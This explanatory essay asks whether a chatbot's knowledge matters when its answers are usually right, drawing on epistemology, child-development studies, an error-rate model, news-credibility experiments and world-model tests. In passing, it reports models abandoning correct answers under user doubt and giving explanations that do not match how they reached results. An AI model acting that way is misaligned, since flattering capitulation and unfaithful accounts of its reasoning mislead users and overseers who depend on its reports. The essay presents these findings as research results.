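# Does it matter whether an AI system knows, if its answers are usually right?

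## What knowledge adds to a correct answer

Chatbots run on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text how to continue and answer text. Chatbots' answers are right more and more often, but many researchers hold that a model only seems to know what it states, and that people who rely on it only seem to learn. Others reply that a source with a good enough record is worth using whatever goes on inside it. The dispute draws on epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Knowledge here means a true belief that is not right by luck, because someone holds it for good reasons or a dependable process produced it. Reliability means the share of a source's answers that are correct over a stated range of questions and conditions.

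Suppose hospital ward staff can ask two sources about drug interactions, and each has answered 950 of 1,000 questions correctly so far. One is a pharmacist who understands how the drugs act in the body. The other has learned which answers usually go with which questions. The staff would have lost nothing on those 1,000 questions by asking only the second source, but they might on later ones. The old pairings may no longer hold when a new drug comes onto the market. The pharmacist may also hesitate before giving a wrong answer, while the other source gives it as smoothly as a right one.

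The staff can also be mistaken about themselves. An illusion of knowing is the impression that a system knows something, or that you know it yourself, when the basis for knowledge is missing. Either mistake can occur without the other. A student who copies a proof from a mathematician's notes and thinks they both know it is right about the mathematician but wrong about himself. A nurse who takes a chatbot's answer as a hint and looks it up in the hospital's drug reference may end up knowing, even if the chatbot never did. Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the name "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording replaces checking and judging. It can involve both mistakes.

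### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares two guides to the town of Larissa, one who knows the way and one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Both get the traveller to Larissa, so Socrates concludes that the second guide is just as good as the first. Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always hit on the right way, while a man with right opinion will do so only sometimes. Socrates replies that a man whose opinion is always right will always be right. This rules out the answer that people who know are right more often, and leaves the question of why anyone should prefer knowledge to true opinion when both are right equally often.

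Socrates argues that true opinions do as much good as knowledge while they stay, but that they do not stay long until reasoning about causes ties them down. He compares them to the statues of the sculptor Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless their owner fastened them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a practical example. A traveller with a merely true opinion about the way may lose confidence when the road seems to start off in the wrong direction, while a traveller who knows the way is less likely to. A language model can similarly drop a right answer as soon as the user expresses doubt.

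Plato's Socrates also suggests that statesmen such as Themistocles guided Athens by good opinion alone, much as soothsayers say many true things without knowing anything about what they say. He thinks this is why the statesmen could not make other people like themselves. If he is right, a source that has only correct opinions cannot teach its users, even though it can guide them.

Twentieth-century philosophers tried to state exactly what makes a true opinion knowledge. Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, for example, held that a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the person has adequate evidence for it or the right to be sure of it. Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that such conditions are not enough. In one of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will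 get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but he does not know it, because his evidence is about Jones, not him.

A machine's answer can be right in the same way. A model might confuse two drugs with similar names and give the maximum dose of the wrong one, which happens to be the same as that of the right one. A test that marks only final answers would count this as a success, but a user who then asked about side effects would get those of the wrong drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Gettier cases peculiar and presumably rare, and some philosophers conclude that nothing of value depends on excluding them. How rare they are among a model's answers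 is an empirical question, and measuring it requires first turning a definition of knowledge into a test.

### Reliable processes and good coffee

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that earlier accounts of justification had left out the causes of belief. In one of his examples, Humperdink has learned a bogus rule from a teacher he has no reason to trust: any "either-or" statement with at least 40 parts is very probably true. He believes one such statement because of the rule, without noticing that one of its parts is "I exist". Nobody can believe anything without existing, so his belief cannot be false. It is still unjustified, because a worthless rule produced it.

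Reliabilism is the family of theories that grew out of this idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* defines the simplest version, in which a person knows something if and only if they believe it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. Goldman left open whether believers can state their justification, or even know that they have one. So a model does not fail the reliabilist test just because it cannot explain how it reached an answer. It may still fail because its process is unreliable or because it has no beliefs, though philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs.

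Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, discusses the standard objections. In one, a clairvoyant has reliable visions, but many people still deny that her beliefs are justified, which suggests that reliability alone is not enough. Another, the generality problem, is more troublesome in practice, because one can describe the process behind a belief in many ways and each description gives a different reliability. For example, a model might be right on 95% of all medical questions, 99% of those about common drugs and 60% of those about drugs that came out last year, and it is unclear which figure applies to a particular answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes the global reliability of a process, across all or many of its uses, from its local reliability in situations linked to the one at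 hand. Most test scores measure global reliability, but a nurse with one question needs the local figure.

Plato's problem arises again even if reliability is measured perfectly. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compares true beliefs with cups of coffee. A good cup from a reliable machine is worth no more than an equally good cup from an unreliable one. A reliable machine is worth having because it tends to make good coffee, but that tendency adds nothing to a cup that is already good. If true belief works like coffee, then a true belief from a reliable process is worth no more than a lucky one. Jonathan Kvanvig and others call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth swamps the value of the process. In *The Swamping Problem Redux*, Kvanvig (2010) makes the general point that adding a valuable property to something valuable does not always make the whole more valuable.

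One reliabilist answer is that a person whose true belief came from a reliable process is more likely to get further true beliefs. Kvanvig objects that this depends on contingent regularities in the world, not on the nature of knowing. The objection has some force as a point about the definition of knowledge, but it matters little to someone choosing a source, who wants to find out about those regularities. Dutant (2013), in *In Defence of Swamping*, accepts that the problem stands and suggests that knowledge only seems more valuable because people confuse value with expected value. That diagnosis fits the user's situation well. The coffee argument concerns a cup that somebody has already tasted, while a person who asks a question usually doesn't yet know whether the answer is right and can only go by what to expect.

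But lottery cases show that expectation cannot be all that knowledge adds to a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Hawthorne's example of a woman who correctly believes that her ticket has lost, but only because the odds of winning are so low. She does not know that it has lost, and she would be foolish to throw it away without checking. If she had read the result in a reliable newspaper, she would know, even though a misprint is more likely than a win and her belief would therefore be less likely to be true.

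If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a source that answers "no" to everybody is right 99.99% of the time but misses every patient. A blood test that is right 99% of the time is less accurate overall but far more useful, because its result depends on the blood. A reliabilist can account for this by measuring reliability separately among people who have the disease, where the first source is never right, but this works only if somebody thinks of the right group to measure.

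### Informants, instruments and a teacher who does not believe

In 1990, Edward Craig asked what people need the concept of knowledge for. He hypothesized that they use it to pick out good informants, so that calling someone a knower recommends him as a person to ask. Someone who asks a question does not yet have the answer, so she cannot judge an informant by checking his answer. She needs some other sign that he is likely to be right, such as his having walked to Larissa before.

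Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information and ties knowledge to informants. A felled tree is a source of information about its age, because anyone can count the rings, but it can't tell anyone its age. An informant cooperates and can work out why the questioner wants to know. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks, which are indicators rather than informants, but allows that some animal signals may be a better comparison. Almotahari's main argument is that assertion in the full sense requires a speaker who is disposed to take the listener's goal properly into account, and that present models cannot have this attitude.

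The opposing argument, which Almotahari quotes from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, is that passengers gain knowledge from an employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker, and if a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, it has the same function and passengers learn from it for the same reason. This seems right for gate numbers, but cooperation matters more when somebody has asked the wrong question. A pharmacist who hears an odd query about a dose will ask which patient it is for, whereas a clock shows the time regardless of why someone looks at it. A chatbot can ask such a question too, and researchers can test whether it does so when it should without first deciding whether it respects anyone.

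Jennifer Lackey's work on testimony, or learning from what others say, goes against Socrates' remark about Themistocles. Her best-known example is Stella, a devout fourth-grade teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately out of duty. Her pupils come to know facts about evolution from a teacher who does not believe them and so, on the usual definition of knowledge, does not know them. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, describes the general view behind the example, that listeners learn from a speaker's statements and not from the speaker's beliefs. Critics answer that Stella's material originally came from someone who did know the facts.

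That answer could also apply to language models, since people with knowledge wrote much of their training text. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, describes models as reliably passing on information whose basis people have already established. So a user can gain knowledge from a model that has none, provided the model reliably repeats good material. Stella meets that condition, but a teacher who mixed the textbook with her own inventions in the same tone of voice would not.

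The user may still gain little. In another of Lackey's examples, a visitor arrives at the station in Chicago, asks the first adult passer-by for the way to the Sears Tower and gets correct directions. Most people would grant that she now knows the way, though most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. But if a street is closed, the directions won't help her find another route, because she doesn't understand the city's layout. On Kvanvig's account, understanding a subject requires grasping how one's beliefs about it fit together. He wants epistemology to concentrate on understanding for a separate reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that knowledge is worth no more than some states that fall short of it, such as justified true belief, while understanding is worth more. A chatbot's user can likewise know a fact and overestimate how much of the subject they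 understand.

### How children judge accurate speakers

If Craig is right about what the concept is for, people should consider more than accuracy when they choose whom to ask. There is evidence that they start doing so early. Einav and Robinson (2011) tested children on this in *When Being Right Is Not Enough*, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Four Year Olds Know That Being Right is Not Enough* describes the procedure. A child showed two puppets pictures of familiar animals, such as an elephant or a cow. Both puppets named every animal correctly, but one always did so unaided and the other always got help from a teddy bear. The experimenters then took the bear away, showed the child a picture of a mongoose and asked which puppet could say what it was.

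Three-year-olds chose the two puppets equally often, but four- and five-year-olds more often chose the one that had managed without help. In a second study, four-year-olds were also more likely to believe what the unaided informant said. Their choice makes practical sense, since the other puppet owed its correct answers to Ted, who was no longer there to help.

In *Success does not imply knowledge*, Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2018) compared two informants who differed even less. One puppet named the toy animal under a cup and then lifted the cup, and the other lifted the cup and then named the animal. Of 32 children aged four and five, 84% judged that the first puppet would know what was under a third cup. In a second experiment with another 32 children, the experimenter secretly changed the animal under that cup before asking. Half of the five-year-olds chose the puppet that had predicted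 correctly, as would be expected from guessing, while 75% of the four-year-olds chose it. There were only 16 children of each age, and the difference between the ages was not statistically reliable, but the pattern suggests that some five-year-olds had noticed that an informant's knowledge can go out of date.

Language models make comparable judgments about other sources. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the records of two fictional forecasters of river levels. One forecaster had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Five of the models gave the better forecaster considerably more credit on a new subject, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. In all six models, that extra credit shrank by about 5 to 18 points on a 100-point scale when the forecaster attributed the forecasts to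 a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, even though the record was the same.

### Two positions

One view is that society needs only reliable sources. People trusted aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it works, and few passengers could say how an airline computes its timetable. According to the swamping argument, which supports this view, the origin of a correct answer adds nothing to its value. Defenders of the view can also account for most of the examples above. If knowledge helps with new drugs, closed streets and missing teddy bears, a source that knows will be right more often in those conditions, and a wide enough test will show it. On this view, someone with a table of a source's reliability for every kind of question would have no further use for the word "knowledge".

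On the opposing view, how a source produces its answers matters even when they are right. Tests cover only the questions someone thought to ask, and for the others, understanding the process may be the best available evidence of whether an answer is right. Hila adds a concern about users, arguing that models are reliable but lack reflective justification, meaning access to well-grounded reasons. On this account, people who accept reliably correct results instead of understanding them weaken the justification for their own beliefs, and when whole professions do so, fewer people remain who can produce or judge such justification. This argument is about what could happen, and it needs evidence from people who use the systems.

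A model's explanation of its answer may not reveal how it reached that answer. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested models on two engineering tasks, compiler optimization and tuning settings for machine learning. When the models could observe little of what determined the result, the success rate of their actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate at which their explanations were correct. When they could observe a lot, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. The study covered only two tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61-point difference between these gaps runs from 33 to 91. Still, the results are enough to show that a model can give a coherent explanation for a success that came about in some other way.

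Much of this disagreement would disappear if sources never made mistakes. The first position is strongest in that case, because there would be nothing to check, although Hila's worry about who will produce new knowledge would remain. Real sources do make mistakes, so it matters how many of those mistakes someone catches.

### Errors that nobody catches

Let e be a source's error rate and c the chance that someone catches an error before it does harm. The undetected error rate u, the share of all answers that are wrong and not caught, is then

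u = e(1 − c)

A better source lowers e. It may also lower c, because people who rarely find mistakes stop looking for them and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Two invented examples show that the overall result can be better or worse.

| | Error rate e | Chance of catching an error c | Undetected error rate u |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, before | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| First example, after | 1% | 2% | 0.98% |
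| Second example, before | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Second example, after | 1% | 10% | 0.9% |

In the first example, users almost stop checking, yet they miss only about a fifth as many errors as before. Errors become ten times rarer, while the chance of missing one roughly doubles, from 50% to 98%. In the second example, errors become only half as common, and the chance of missing one rises by a factor of 2.25, from 40% to 90%. Out of 100,000 answers, the source now gets 1,000 wrong instead of 2,000, but users miss 900 errors instead of 800.

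In general, u falls only if the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the chance of missing an error grows. An improvement that brings the new error rate below the old undetected rate always lowers u, even if all checking stops, because u can never exceed e. The first example meets this condition, since 1% is less than 5%, but the second does not, since 1% is more than 0.8%.

Knowledge can affect both e and c. A source that works out its answers from an accurate picture of the subject should make fewer errors on unfamiliar questions, which lowers e. Declining to answer when it lacks grounds also lowers e, and giving reasons that a reader can follow up raises c. The user's own knowledge also raises c, so a user who wrongly believes he understands the subject is worse at checking answers than he thinks.

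The formula leaves out the severity of errors. It counts a misspelled street name and a tenfold overdose as one error each, so u can fall while harm rises. A fuller calculation would weight each kind of error by the damage it does and estimate c for each kind separately, since people may catch the harmless ones more easily.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors tend to occur together. If 1,000 doctors each make their own mistakes on 1% of cases, a second opinion will often expose them. If all 1,000 consult the same model, with the same 1% error rate, they may all make the same mistake about the same drug on the same day, and a second opinion from a colleague who uses that model helps little. Correlation also matters when a plan depends on several answers. A plan that needs ten correct answers, each with an independent 1% chance of error, goes wrong almost 10% of the time.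 When the errors cluster, fewer plans fail, but those that do may fail at several points together.

Finally, e and c apply to the conditions under which they were measured. A distribution shift, in which the cases a system handles start to differ from those it was trained or tested on, can raise e, and the old figures won't show the increase. The ward's second source, which gave 950 right answers out of 1,000, would undergo such a shift in the week the new drug arrived. After months of good answers, the staff might by then have had little recent practice in looking for errors.

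## Language models rating the credibility of news sites

The term "epistemia" comes from an experiment on telling reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. Two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, rate thousands of news sites by explicit rules, so researchers can compare a model's verdict on an outlet with an expert one. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for six models. It used news as a convenient test bed for its main question, which was whether a model that reaches the experts' verdict does so by a process at all like theirs.

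### Verdicts on 2,286 home pages

The team began with 7,715 English-language outlets based in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Many of the sites had closed, blocked foreign visitors or prevented automatic downloading. All six models returned a usable verdict on 2,286 outlets. NewsGuard, which assesses editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy, rates 1,188 of these as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable.

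The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B, all of which now have stronger successors. Each model received the text of a home page and had to label the outlet "reliable" or "unreliable". The prompt gave no examples and no definition of reliability. The model also had to place the outlet on a five-point scale from left to right and list keywords to justify the rating, keywords from the page that had decided the rating, and keywords to summarise the content.

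The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called 32% of the reliable outlets unreliable (about 380), and Llama 4 Maverick 35% (about 416). Loru and colleagues suggest that a home page may not show everything NewsGuard considers, such as how an outlet corrects mistakes or who owns it.

Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 916 of the same outlets as low, medium or high in credibility. For outlets rated low or high, the models' agreement with it often exceeded 90%. GPT-4o mini labeled 75% of the medium outlets unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. A medium outlet has no correct label when the only choices are "reliable" and "unreliable", so these figures mostly show how credible an outlet had to be for each model to label it reliable.

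### Errors that lean one way

Overall agreement averages over outlets of every political leaning, so the team also calculated the models' error rate for each combination of NewsGuard's political and reliability labels. They drew 40 outlets from each combination and repeated the draw 10,000 times. Among outlets that NewsGuard rates as reliable, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. They tended to overrate centrist and left-leaning outlets.

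When the models rated an outlet unreliable, the keywords they picked from its page often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable outlets they picked references to editorial standards, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often picked "local news". The summaries of the two groups overlapped a great deal, so both kinds of outlet were covering similar subjects. Loru and colleagues think the skew probably reflects training text in which extremist language and misinformation often occur together, rather than a partisan preference. If so, the models would rate a careful conservative newspaper lower because it shares vocabulary with conspiracy sites.

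High average accuracy can hide errors concentrated in one group, as an invented example shows. Suppose a platform uses a model to demote unreliable outlets, and 100 of 1,000 reliable outlets lean right. If the model wrongly demotes 40% of the right-leaning outlets and 5% of the others, it makes 85 mistakes and is right about 91.5% of the reliable outlets. But a reliable right-leaning outlet is eight times as likely to be demoted as any other reliable outlet.

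Such labels can also affect what readers believe. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested AI fact checks of political headlines. According to their abstract, which Complexity Digest reprints, the fact checks can lower belief in true news that the model has wrongly labelled false.

So the skew is a practical problem, and it probably arises because the models rely on a cue that usually goes with unreliability instead of on what makes an outlet unreliable. However, the researchers found it by measuring errors separately for each political leaning, without settling whether the models know anything. This supports the view that a wide enough test will reveal whatever matters. But political leaning is an obvious way to divide news outlets, and nobody may think to check for a similar skew against, say, outlets with many immigrant writers. The result also depends on NewsGuard's labels being correct.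 If NewsGuard is too lenient towards right-leaning outlets, some of the ratings counted as errors are correct.

### One procedure for people and machines

For the second part of the study, the team built a chain of agents, each a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash with one job. The first agent chose and ranked five of six criteria before receiving any of the outlet's content. The six criteria were factual accuracy, author accountability, ownership transparency, diversity of perspectives, manipulative language and professional writing. Two more agents fetched the home page and up to two articles. Five others then each scored the outlet from 1 to 5 on one criterion and explained the score. A last agent combined the scores and explanations into a verdict of "reliable" or "unreliable".

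Fifty Italian-speaking adults with no training in judging sources followed the same steps in a laboratory at Sapienza University in Rome. Each chose and ranked five criteria, then browsed six Italian news sites under a time limit, reading up to two articles on each. The session took 15 to 20 minutes. Together the participants covered 37 outlets, and the agents could process 27 of these.

On those 27 outlets, the participants' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents flagged every outlet that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but they also rejected many that it considers reliable. Of the sources that the participants trusted, the agents called 77% unreliable. Their perfect score on unreliable outlets is less impressive because a rater that rejects most outlets will miss few bad ones.

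Loru and colleagues compare the agents' severity with a known human tendency to doubt true news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled data from 67 experimental articles, covering 194,438 participants. They found that people are somewhat better at rating false news as false than true news as true, but also that people rate true news as considerably more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. So the poor performance of 50 volunteers judging whole outlets in a few minutes is weak evidence about how well people judge news in general.

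Participants and agents almost always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently put ownership transparency in their top three, while the participants seldom chose it and often placed it last. The participants cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Professional fact-checkers also look into who is behind a site, and often leave the site to find out what others say about it.

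This result fits the idea of epistemia poorly. The published article's abstract lists a tendency to confuse linguistic form with epistemic reliability among the effects of the models' approach. But in the direct comparison, the people gave more weight than the agents did to how the writing sounded, and the agents' criteria were closer to those of professionals. Loru and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this pattern from training text about fact-checking. That may be true, but many human fact-checkers also learned their criteria from a manual.

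### Different reasons or different stated reasons

The models wrote their keywords and ranked criteria in response to prompts, and these may have little to do with how they reached their verdicts. Chacón Sartori's engineering experiments, for example, found that a model's explanations don't always match its successes. The same doubt applies to the human participants, who also only reported their criteria. Yet Loru and colleagues say that when people put factual accuracy first, this probably reflects deliberate reasoning about content, whereas in models it seems to come from word associations. The rankings can't support that distinction, because people and models both put factual accuracy first, and the participants' verdicts don't support it either.

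A second test gives better evidence because it changed what the models could see. The researchers gave them only an outlet's web address and still asked for a rating based on the site's content. Performance was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the home page. GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79, so reading the page hardly helped it. Even with the home page, the models apparently based much of their rating on what they remembered about the outlet.

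Memory can be a reasonable basis for a rating. A journalism professor could also rate a famous newspaper from its name, relying on a reputation that other people had good grounds for. But reputation is no help with an outlet that opened last week, and it misleads when a new owner fires the editors or a fake site imitates a well-known address. The professor would probably mention that she hadn't looked at the site. The models had only two labels to choose from, so the test could not show whether their answers would have included the same caveat.

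Other researchers have varied the source and the content separately. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 topics and found that information about the source systematically shifted the evaluations. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* describes a test in which newer models classified cancer trials as the researchers removed more and more of the content. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both started at 96% accuracy, which fell to 82% and 88% respectively when they had only a trial's title. The models therefore used the text on that task, although they could classify most trials correctly from the title alone.

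A similar test for news would swap the home pages of a conspiracy site and a respected newspaper while keeping their addresses the same. This would show whether the model based its verdict on the page's content or on the reputation of the site normally found at that address, whatever keywords it gave. Loru and colleagues did not run this test. Their results show that the agents and the participants stated different criteria and that the models could do much of the task from memory, but not how far the underlying reasons differ.

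The article's claims about this are mostly cautious. Its abstract says only that word associations and statistical expectations could influence the models' evaluations. One of the researchers behind the concept makes a stronger claim in Scientific American, that models often match human answers for reasons that don't resemble human reasoning. The news experiment is not enough to establish this stronger claim.

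### The seven fault lines

Loru and colleagues had defined epistemia as an illusion of knowledge. In December 2025, two months after their experiment appeared, its senior author and two colleagues developed the idea into a general theory. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) defines epistemia as a structural condition, which shifts the emphasis from a mistake users make to how the systems work.

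They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each link between tokens has a probability that depends on the text so far. The model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. On their account, nothing in this process separates true continuations from false ones, so the model produces invented facts and correct ones in the same way. They then divide human judgment into seven stages and contrast each with a stage in a language model.

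| Fault line | People | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make sense of a whole situation | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have goals and emotions | Have no aims of their own |
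| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Cannot monitor uncertainty and must always produce an output |
| Value | Have something at stake in their judgments | Predict words with nothing at stake |

Some of these contrasts matter more than others when deciding whether to trust an answer. People rely on thermometers, which also have no goals and nothing at stake. The rows on causality and metacognition matter more, because a source that follows correlations will fail when they break, and one that can't detect its own uncertainty will give no warning. Experiments can also contradict the claims in these two rows. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words do not express an internal confidence signal. If models wrote such words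 mostly before wrong answers, users could still benefit from them.

The random-walk description also leaves out how a language model computes its probabilities, which is what matters. If a weather forecaster announced a probability of rain and then drew lots to decide what to say, the output would be random, but the probability could still come from an excellent model of the atmosphere. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu et al., 2025) reports that models have an internal evaluative state and keep their reasoning consistent with it, even when this makes the reasoning less factually accurate. This finding is evidence against the idea that verdicts come only from one likely word following another. It also supports the suspicion that the reasons a model gives may be made to fit its verdict.

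Several philosophers argue that models have something resembling knowledge. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, argues that they construct "a representational world within", though she does not think they refer to the world outside. *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models* argues that they are capable of a form of knowledge, which may fall short of justified true belief. Both arguments are conceptual, and a representation can be wrong. Experimenters have looked for such representations directly, for instance by checking whether a model that gives correct street directions has an accurate internal map.

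Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that researchers only partly understand how models arrive at judgments and how far this resembles human reasoning. They cite the news experiment and "Counterfeit judgments in large language models", a 2025 commentary by Perc in the same journal. This is hard to reconcile with their unqualified statements elsewhere that models build no causal picture of the world and have no metacognition.

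### What harm the theory predicts

The theory's boldest claim is that epistemia "persists even when outputs are accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned". Calibrated means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If epistemia is the absence of certain human processes inside the machine, the claim is true by definition. No test score could count against it, but it also doesn't imply any harm by itself. A pocket calculator lacks everything in the human column of the table, yet accountants can use it safely with little checking because it is right across the whole range of sums they give it. A chatbot's accuracy varies from question to question, often without any change in tone, so there is good reason for caution, but the reason is the risk of errors rather than the absence of human processes.

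Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that chatbots lead people to stop evaluating claims. A search engine lists documents for readers to compare, while a chatbot gives them one finished text. They argue that even a correct answer can do damage if it trains people and institutions to accept fluent text in place of well-founded belief. They expect users' confidence to grow faster than the systems' ability to justify it, and worry that a single interface will displace peer review and second opinions.

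Observation could refute these claims about people. Researchers could plant errors in a chatbot's answers and in a list of search results, then compare how many readers catch in each. If the theory is right, readers will catch a smaller share of the chatbot's errors. Few errors would get through if the source were wrong only once in 10,000 answers. But its users might still lose the ability to judge for themselves, which would matter when a case was unfamiliar to the source or when users had to decide without it.

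The news experiment can't test any of this, because it compared people with models and its 50 participants never saw a model's verdict. Studies of users, such as the same group's work on when people answer "I don't know", bear more directly on whether epistemia does harm.

The researchers who developed the theory also propose testing whether a model asks for missing information, declines to answer when it should, changes its conclusions when causes change, and copes when familiar correlations break. A model that passed these tests would be safer to rely on, but the tests measure behaviour. If epistemia persists however a model behaves, then passing them makes no difference to it, and it is unclear why anyone should worry about the epistemia that remains.

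### A reply from Milan and Berlin

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent answers but object to the comparison behind it. The table describes people as having bodies, colleagues, instruments and institutions that correct them, but it describes the model without the documents it can search, the people who review its output or the organisation that decides how to use it. They argue that much of the contrast follows from this choice. They add that people also reason from correlations, misjudge their own confidence and fail to suspend judgment, and that written records, replication and hostile reviewers make up for some of these faults.

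The news experiment supports them on this point, although they do not discuss its results. The human participants had all seven capacities, but their verdicts were unrelated to NewsGuard's. They lacked NewsGuard's explicit criteria and its structured way of applying them.

Cabitza and Colombo therefore want to assess the whole practice, from the prompt to the person responsible for the result. They compare two clinicians who use the same model. One asks it directly, while the other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the clinician to verify and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. The second clinician has a better chance of noticing a mistake, even if the model has no more knowledge than in the first case.

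They also point out that a correct but incomplete answer can present a disputed matter as settled, a fault that accuracy scores miss. When GPT-4o mini labels an outlet of medium credibility "unreliable", for example, the reader sees the same label that the worst conspiracy sites get. Showing the evidence and the disagreement would fix this without changing the model.

The two sides disagree most about how much such additions achieve. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call document retrieval and similar tools partial remedies that can make matters worse, because an answer with sources looks more authoritative while responsibility for it stays unclear. Cabitza and Colombo reply that this verdict comes from looking for knowledge only inside the model, though they too warn against citations that nobody can use to check a claim. Cabitza and Colombo's example with clinicians is a thought experiment,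 and a busy doctor might sign every statement without reading the guideline. Visible sources may help people catch more errors or only make them trust the answer more, depending on how often people open the sources and whether the sources support what the model wrote.

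## Correct routes and orbits from models with a wrong map

A world model is a system's internal representation of how a domain is structured, such as a street map, which it can use to work out answers. Researchers cannot easily tell whether a language model has one for a subject like news, because nobody can write down the correct representation to compare it with. For streets and planets, the correct representation is known, so researchers can train a model only on routes or orbits and then check whether it has learned the map or the law of gravity.

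### Taxi directions in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They took the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides and a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each ride as a line of text giving the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained models from scratch to predict the next direction, without giving them a map.

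One model learned from the shortest route for each ride. A second learned from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks through the streets. The largest models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the next turns they chose were legal. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

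But legal turns are weak evidence that a model has the right map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four played on a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore devised two tests that look further ahead. The first uses pairs of different routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination still to reach. Any continuation that is legal after one route must be legal after the other, since the taxi is in the same place. For each pair, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted as possible after the first route and checked whether it also accepted them after the second. The pair failed if there was a single mismatch. The share of pairs that pass is called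 compression precision.

The second test uses routes to different places. Driving four blocks north may be legal from one intersection but lead into the river from another, and the test measures how many such differences the model detects. A model with the correct map would score 1.00 on both tests. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 on compression and detected only 20% of the differences. The random-walk model scored 0.50 and detected nearly all of them.

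The team also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route made no sense otherwise. The map still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map drawn from them was much closer to the real one. They concluded that occasional slips in following a good map could not explain the model's errors.

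### Detours

They ask, "Does it matter that the transformer has an incoherent world model?" A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. To find out, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the model continue. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
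|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A rough calculation shows how fragile the shortest-path model was. Routes in its training data had about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance at each turn, the share of such routes that meet at least one detour is

1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32%

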